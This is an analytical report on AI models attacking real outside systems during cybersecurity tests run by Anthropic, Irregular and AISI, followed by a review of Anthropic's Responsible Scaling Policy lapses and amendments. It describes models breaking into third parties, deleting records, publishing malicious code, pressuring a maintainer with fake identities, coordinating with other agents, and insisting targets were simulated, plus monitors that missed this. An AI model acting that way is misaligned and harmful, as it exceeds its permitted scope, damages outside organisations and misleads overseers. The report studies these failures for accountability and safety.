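A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied mostly on one safeguard, the correct set-up of the test environment. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic examined in July involved an intrusion, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including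 any of them.

### Harm to outside organisations

| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | What the model did when signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth, but says the model had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one company | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
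| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's systems | Maintained that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's online application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects and said the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did not mention then that the model had deleted records, which it reported in September. The malicious package from Mythos 5 was public for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it.

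Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations affected by the July incidents, and neither had noticed an intrusion. They might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not searched its records. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described almost the same error. Irregular had told it six days earlier that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a capture-the-flag test. OpenAI's prompt had also said there was no internet access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model found credentials for the site and used them. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was continuing. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident also began with a fictional company whose name matched a real domain, so the two models may have been attempting the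 same exercise.

EconoTimes also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had confirmed a similar case in May, when one of its Gemini models reached systems at three companies during a test run by Irregular. Developers hire outside testers partly to get a wider variety of tests than they could build themselves, but one unnoticed setting can affect every developer that hires the same firm. Any of Irregular's customers could have found the problem by reading their own transcripts closely. Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so, although OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

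### The search for other incidents

Anthropic moved quickly at first. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff let ExploitGym continue after tracing an alert to its agents.

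The review in July covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. To find these runs quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents, which missed a batch of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed on 9 September that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for METR's scrutiny had helped Anthropic find a mistake once before, when it discovered its 2025 misunderstanding of how its training affected models' reasoning.

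Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four was a useful check on the method, but a small one. Suppose the search had a chance *m* of missing any given incident, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all four would be

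P = (1 − m)⁴

If *m* were 50%, the search would still have a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of catching all four incidents. Catching all four therefore makes it unlikely that the search misses more than half of such incidents, but does not show that it misses very few. The miss rate is probably lower than these four results alone suggest, because the search covered so much material. But Anthropic already knew about the four incidents and could have adjusted its method until it caught them.

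Using Claude as the reviewer adds another uncertainty. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. The large search caught that incident, but it might have missed a similar case with more persuasive reasoning.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

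In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself does not behave as its developer intends. Claude had been told it was offline and asked to break into something. In its chains of thought, it repeatedly described the systems it found as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that it had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

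By 31 August Anthropic had changed its assessment and blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: their reasoning favoured whatever let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The best evidence for the change came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, altered the information it was given and watched whether it acted differently. As the evidence that its targets were real grew stronger, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but generally continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, it should have backed off as that evidence grew.

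Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the original run, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident, which suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model's commitment to its task had affected how it interpreted that evidence. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if they said that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its statements did not match its internal state.

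The July example, in which the internal research model stopped its attack, also became less reassuring. When researchers reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck the first time.

The original explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the test network and the names matched. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to continue. A prompt that clearly listed the permitted targets might well have prevented that incident.

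Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. That is compatible with its later criticism of the models, because the open connection made the harm possible and the behaviour of Mythos 5 in particular made it much more likely. The open connection does not excuse ignoring signs that the systems belonged to someone else.

Some of that behaviour may have come from earlier operational problems. In its August post, Anthropic said training tasks that reward cheating or that a model cannot complete honestly contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During a month-long freeze that spring, it flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. Human reviewers had also sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its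 automated monitors.

To see what such defects could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents. The September investigation found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

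### What the correction means for early postmortems

Anthropic had reason to be careful in July. It had expressed doubts in April about how fully models report their reasoning, and its training errors had let graders see some of Mythos 5's chains of thought. Nobody has shown that this exposure affected what the model wrote during the incident.

Anthropic published its first account a week after opening the review. The account was right about most of what the companies could establish from records, including the open connection, the dates and the number of intrusions in the transcripts it covered. It was less reliable about whether the search was complete and why the models had acted as they did, because both questions needed weeks of further work.

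The main revisions were also all unfavourable to Anthropic. There was another incident, a model had deleted records as well as reading them, Mythos 5 had behaved worse than first described, and the best-behaved model might just have been lucky. The company's estimates of how often it had graded its models' reasoning had also become less favourable. Anthropic was not necessarily hiding anything, because further searching can add incidents to a count but will rarely remove them. But a company also has an interest in blaming a setting rather than the model it sells. It therefore seems sensible to treat the incident count in an early postmortem as a minimum, and its explanation of a model's motives as provisional.

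None of this is a good argument for waiting, because the July post led other people to check their tests sooner than a complete investigation would have allowed, and Anthropic had warned that details might change. It could have published just as early by reporting what the models had written and leaving open whether they believed it. Its September correction was unusually direct, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

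### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI's incident began as a comparison between two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

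Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the intended test and took 19 actions against real people or outside services. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, and the rest follows from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
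| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. It also described the incident as the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

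The figures in the table do not reliably show how often each model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Claude did not try to coordinate with other agents in any of Anthropic's four incidents.

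AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July and within about an hour had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved, but the agents had by then been active for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through a network used to disguise internet traffic. AISI had no monitor checking whether the agents stayed within the limits of their task, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

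Some of the prompts were also wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that these prompts put a network off limits even though the intended solution required it. Mythos 5 received these instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven. As with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks at OpenAI, the testers had given agents a goal they could not reach by permitted means. But AISI found that some agents also went out of bounds when their instructions were correct.

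The prompts did not tell agents how they could use the internet either. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

AISI stressed that its test conditions did not reflect how developers make such models available to the public. That is true, but a few organisations have comparable access. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic provides Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work, without the filters used in Fable 5, the related model that is generally available. Those partners do not normally tell Mythos 5 to break into a practice network, so the risk is probably much lower than in the test, but some risk remains.

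AISI's later research supports Anthropic's correction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in a simulation.

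### A wrong setting and an outdated decision

The open connection was a clear operational error because Anthropic and Irregular had intended the environment to be sealed. AISI's faulty prompts were also operational errors. Its internet access worked exactly as planned, but the plan had become too risky.

AISI says it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original decision may have been reasonable at the time, and AISI does not appear to have broken a specific rule, changed a promise or knowingly acted against one. The case therefore does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of gap between promise and practice.

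There was a good argument for allowing internet access. Without it, a model can look less capable than it would be in the hands of a real attacker, and governments need to know what such an attacker could do. But AISI could have allowed access to the tools agents needed and blocked most other sites. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the ones in which it asked models to hack.

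The timing also counts against AISI. Its runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That was not long to reconsider an established practice, but the disclosure was an obvious reason to ask whether tests with open internet access should go ahead. Anthropic had discovered by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, but it is unclear whether Anthropic warned AISI before the alert of 28 July.

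For an organisation like AISI, an outdated decision is arguably more worrying than a wrong setting. Any competent team can mistype an address or misunderstand a supplier, and a routine check can catch many such mistakes. Checking the settings would not have caught AISI's problem, because they were based on outdated assumptions about what models could do. AISI was better placed than almost anyone to notice this, since its main job is tracking how quickly models are improving.

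The contrast with Anthropic is only partial. Anthropic acknowledged that tests containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, and that it needs to change how it thinks about their risks as models improve. The earlier assumption that such tests were low-risk probably helps explain why so few people were watching them and why the wrong setting went unnoticed for months.

### What each body changed

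Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests. It then built software that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. In a wider check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found other misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

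It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to accept a set of practices:

- Keep the test offline by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

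In response to the July incidents, Anthropic wants prompts to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open, the second wording becomes false and encourages the model to treat real websites as simulated, while the first still applies.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better checks on test design. It also began auditing old tests, and iTnews reported that it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, said the institute had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations, although some work remained. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.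 This addresses the outdated decision better than a one-off repair would, because someone must reconsider the risk each time.

OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves outside tests that involve internet access or reduced safeguards, and to bring other developers and testers together to agree on common practices. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and said it would publish a paper on running them securely. By early November it had not announced a date for the paper.

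Newer models may also be less likely to cause such incidents. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident using a capture-the-flag task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real target.

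According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Settling this would require tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work, which are difficult to build without putting real targets at risk. In the meantime, it seems wiser to rely on isolation than on the models' restraint. AISI (2026) takes this view, writing that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

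### METR's investigations

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents. METR is to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. AISI said in August that it also intended to work with METR on an independent review, but they had not yet settled its scope. In late October, XenoSpectrum described that review as still to come.

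As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation. If the eight weeks began around the time of the announcement, they have passed, but Anthropic had said it would give METR as much time as it needed, so the delay is not evidence of a problem. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry into OpenAI's agents still seems to be the only detailed investigation of such an incident that METR has published.

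METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic since September, but neither is a substitute for the incident investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the company's August Risk Report, using only the internal version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. If Anthropic applies similar redactions to the incident investigation, METR may be able to check the company's account thoroughly but show readers little of the evidence.

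METR also runs tests of this kind. It said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update (METR, 2026).

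## Anthropic's scaling policy: late evaluations, amended rules and the dropped pause

Anthropic has had detailed written rules since September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It has failed to follow some of them and has amended the policy at least eight times. In February 2026 it dropped the most important rule, a pledge to stop training and releasing dangerous models if it lacked adequate protections, regardless of what other companies did.

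### How the original policy worked

Under the RSP's if-then commitments, a model that reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, required a set of protections against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right protections for models several generations away.

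Anthropic was supposed to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The pledge was never quite absolute, because that version allowed interim measures while the company finished its ASL-3 safeguards.

A pledge like this works only if the company notices when a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic therefore promised to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were also supposed to include a sixfold safety buffer, so that they would give a warning well before a model became dangerous.

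Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute. A test with a sixfold buffer should give a warning at 100 units. If a model at 100 units falls just short of triggering that warning, Anthropic must test again by 400 units, which is still below 600.

### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its scaling policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four instances where it had not met "the full letter of its requirements". Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates and says all four posed minimal risk.

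Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let its teams get better results from the tests, and a three-day delay seems unlikely to have mattered. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, which was more significant than the missed deadline. It kept the fourfold compute rule, so a much larger model would still have needed testing sooner.

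The company had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it considered better, without amending the policy. The old wording was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. If the new tests were better, the change improved safety. But a developer that can replace its tests without an amendment could also choose easier ones, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

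Probably the most important lapse was that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to show everything it can do. One is asking the model to write out a chain of thought. Another is best-of-N, in which the model attempts a task *N* times and the tester keeps the best result. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone trying to misuse the model could keep trying, so a single-attempt test may badly understate the danger. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much, and said that its internal report had disclosed that the techniques were missing.

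Finally, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on rough predictions instead, because nobody could reliably forecast what a model with six times the effective compute could do. This is a good reason for not meeting the requirement, but it also means that Anthropic had promised a margin it did not know how to measure. The problem would have been worse if the tests in that domain also lacked elicitation techniques, since the buffer was partly meant to absorb errors from poor elicitation.

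Anthropic was probably right that these lapses did little harm. It did not activate ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025, for a later generation of models, so its 2024 models were probably well short of the threshold. In three of the four cases, however, its remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. Each change had a plausible justification, but a company can improve its compliance this way without improving its testing. Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

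### The amendments of 2025

In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would define the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was approaching them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic's scaling policy now included high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign evaluations. The article also questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

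An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must propose any change. The board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This process makes hasty changes harder, but everyone who votes on a change belongs to Anthropic's management or board.

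"Quietly" fairly describes how most readers would have experienced the change, since only a careful reader would have found it. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. Its summary on the updates page mentions new thresholds and a general commitment to reconsider them, but not the dropped promise. The changelog, reproduced in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, does disclose the removal. There the company explains that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so defining tests one level ahead would add needless complexity.

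Anthropic amended the policy again on 14 May, days before it released Opus 4. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to bypass the public model's safeguards than to steal the weights. This account of the risk seems reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it, which makes it difficult to tell whether the company had reconsidered the danger or found the original requirement too hard.

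### Biological filters left off for eleven months

A later failure to apply the ASL-3 protections was much more serious than any of the 2024 lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, based on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models. A software flag intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have drawn attention to suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers whom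 ASL-3 protections are meant to stop.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided Sonnet 5 didn't miss conversations it should have flagged.

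In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day.

The missing filters were an operational error and probably also breached Anthropic's own policy. Since version 2.0, the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, but only if Anthropic used access controls and monitoring instead. On these platforms, the monitoring was off and the screening was often poor. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its first Risk Report had not considered the platforms.

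### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published that first Risk Report on 24 February 2026 together with version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations describe the protections that would keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

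It also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for better protections, which Anthropic calls "public goals" rather than hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives Anthropic's argument about how large the risk from its models is and whether the benefits justify it. The company must obtain an outside review of the report if the models are highly capable and the public version omits important evidence. Anthropic had already begun pilot reviews, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one part of the first report did not adequately support its conclusion.

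Anthropic did not drop every promise to delay. An appendix covers two situations involving highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

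Neither promise to delay applies if one reckless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. The promises are therefore weakest in a close race with incautious rivals, when the temptation to release a model too early would probably be greatest.

The new policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what other developers are doing. This rule is specific enough that Anthropic could deliberately break it, so the company can still be held to some of the policy.

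### The versions since February

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set the first thresholds and protections, with the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds and dropped the promise to define tests one level ahead |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
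| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause and added Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

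Version 3.4 appears to be the latest in force. Some of the recent changes strengthen the policy, particularly the Trust's new powers over outside review, though by August the Trust had not used its power to request a review. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This lets the company decide whether to pause, which the old pledge was meant to settle in advance.

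The changes to the thresholds are more worrying. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" capable groups make something far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The Next Web reports that the model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They may well have met the old one. The change probably had little practical effect, because version 3.0 required only that Anthropic extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and draw up advice for policymakers. But Anthropic still changed a threshold that its models had reached or were about to reach.

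Version 3.4 similarly narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. If AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the former pace, they would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic argues that the slowdown and the help from AI could continue to cancel out, but they could also stop doing so, and progress might then accelerate quickly. This threshold matters more than the one for weapons because it defines the "highly capable" models that trigger compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay.

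### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. It says that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also defends the change, arguing that rigid promises were a mistake when rivals do not stop.

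The company also found its thresholds harder to use than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Evidence like this was unlikely to persuade governments or competitors to act.

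Some of the protections may also have been impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

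These are serious reasons, but Anthropic writes that when it made the promise in 2023, it already expected some of the later protections to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would have stepped in by then. It could have made the pledge conditional on government action. It made the pledge unconditional, so employees, lawmakers and other developers could reasonably take it at face value.

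Zvi Mowshowitz is among the critics who say that people had relied on the old promises. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case should not count, "because that is what commitments are for". He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a decision under it is pending, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He also thinks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models to release seem good so far.

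The timing gives his argument some support, because the old rules were close to imposing a heavy burden on Anthropic when it withdrew them. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy and, on the same day, began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. This does not prove that Anthropic changed the policy to accommodate Mythos, and it had published an additional risk report on Opus 4.6 as a precaution.

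Anthropic at least published a long explanation of this change and acknowledged that it was giving up an earlier promise, which it had not done clearly in March 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. GovAI values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's view seems the fairest, although it assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise, which nobody can now verify.

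### Did the early release of Mythos Preview break the policy?

In April 2026 some readers of the new policy concluded that Anthropic had already broken it. The claim seems to come from a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*. *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP* (Smith, 2026), a news site article labelled as AI-generated, repeats the claim but adds no independent evidence, since its only named source is the post.

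The claim depends on a rule in version 3.0. When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April, when it announced the model. But its partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and according to the announcement, many of the partners had already been using Mythos "for several weeks". If giving them the model was a public deployment, the discussion came several weeks late.

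The policy did not define a public deployment, and the answer changes with the meaning:

- If any release outside Anthropic counts, the company broke the rule.
- If only a release to the general public counts, the rule never applied. Anthropic had decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available.
- If the wider release announced on 7 April counts but the earlier one does not, Anthropic complied. The wider release added more than 40 organisations to the original partners.

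The post makes a good case against the last of these readings, since it is hard to see why adding 40 organisations would make a release public when including a dozen of the world's most important technology and finance companies did not. The post also points out that Anthropic quoted this rule in the model's system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that the company thought the rule applied. A commenter replied that the passage might have been copied from an earlier card, or written when Anthropic still planned a general release. The commenter thought "public" naturally meant that ordinary people could use the model.

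That is also the ordinary meaning of the word, so the claim of a violation remains unproven. But Anthropic wrote the rule and could have defined the term, and if it meant what it wrote in its system card, it probably missed a step. Another commenter complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies it will do something and then, when challenged, says it never technically promised to.

The post also considers a rule that Anthropic must publish a similar discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Mythos Preview was in internal use from 24 February, so a determination on that day would have made the discussion due by about 25 March. Anthropic met the deadline only if it made the determination on or after 9 March, or never made one. It described the risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models",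 which doesn't settle whether the extra risk was significant. The post treats this part of the case as unclear, and this is right because the policy set no deadline for making the determination.

Even on the least favourable reading, Anthropic published a required document a few weeks late. The author thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign that the company may be unable "to create and follow a checklist". Anthropic has revised the relevant section several times since. In version 3.4, the rule still refers to models that the company "publicly" deploys, and the 30-day period still begins only when Anthropic decides a model qualifies.

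### How employees can report a violation

Anthropic's employees are better placed than outsiders to notice breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and they can report them anonymously or under their own names. The company published its procedure for these reports in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, explains that anonymous reports go through an outside reporting tool called NAVEX. The procedure covers only suspected RSP breaches. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time.

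Reports originally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own conduct. Version 3.0 gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A board member must receive any report about the officer. Anthropic expanded the procedure in February 2026 so that employees can also ask informally whether something might be a violation.

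Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record of its findings. The board receives a summary of all reports every quarter, including unsubstantiated ones. If an investigation confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may", but need not, tell the public. It also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting problems, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

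AIWI welcomed the publication, noting that OpenAI, the only other major AI company to have published such a policy, did so after a scandal. AIWI was also encouraged that Anthropic had promised to monitor how well the procedure works. It wants the company to publish how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of public violations means that staff have found none or that they are reluctant to report them.

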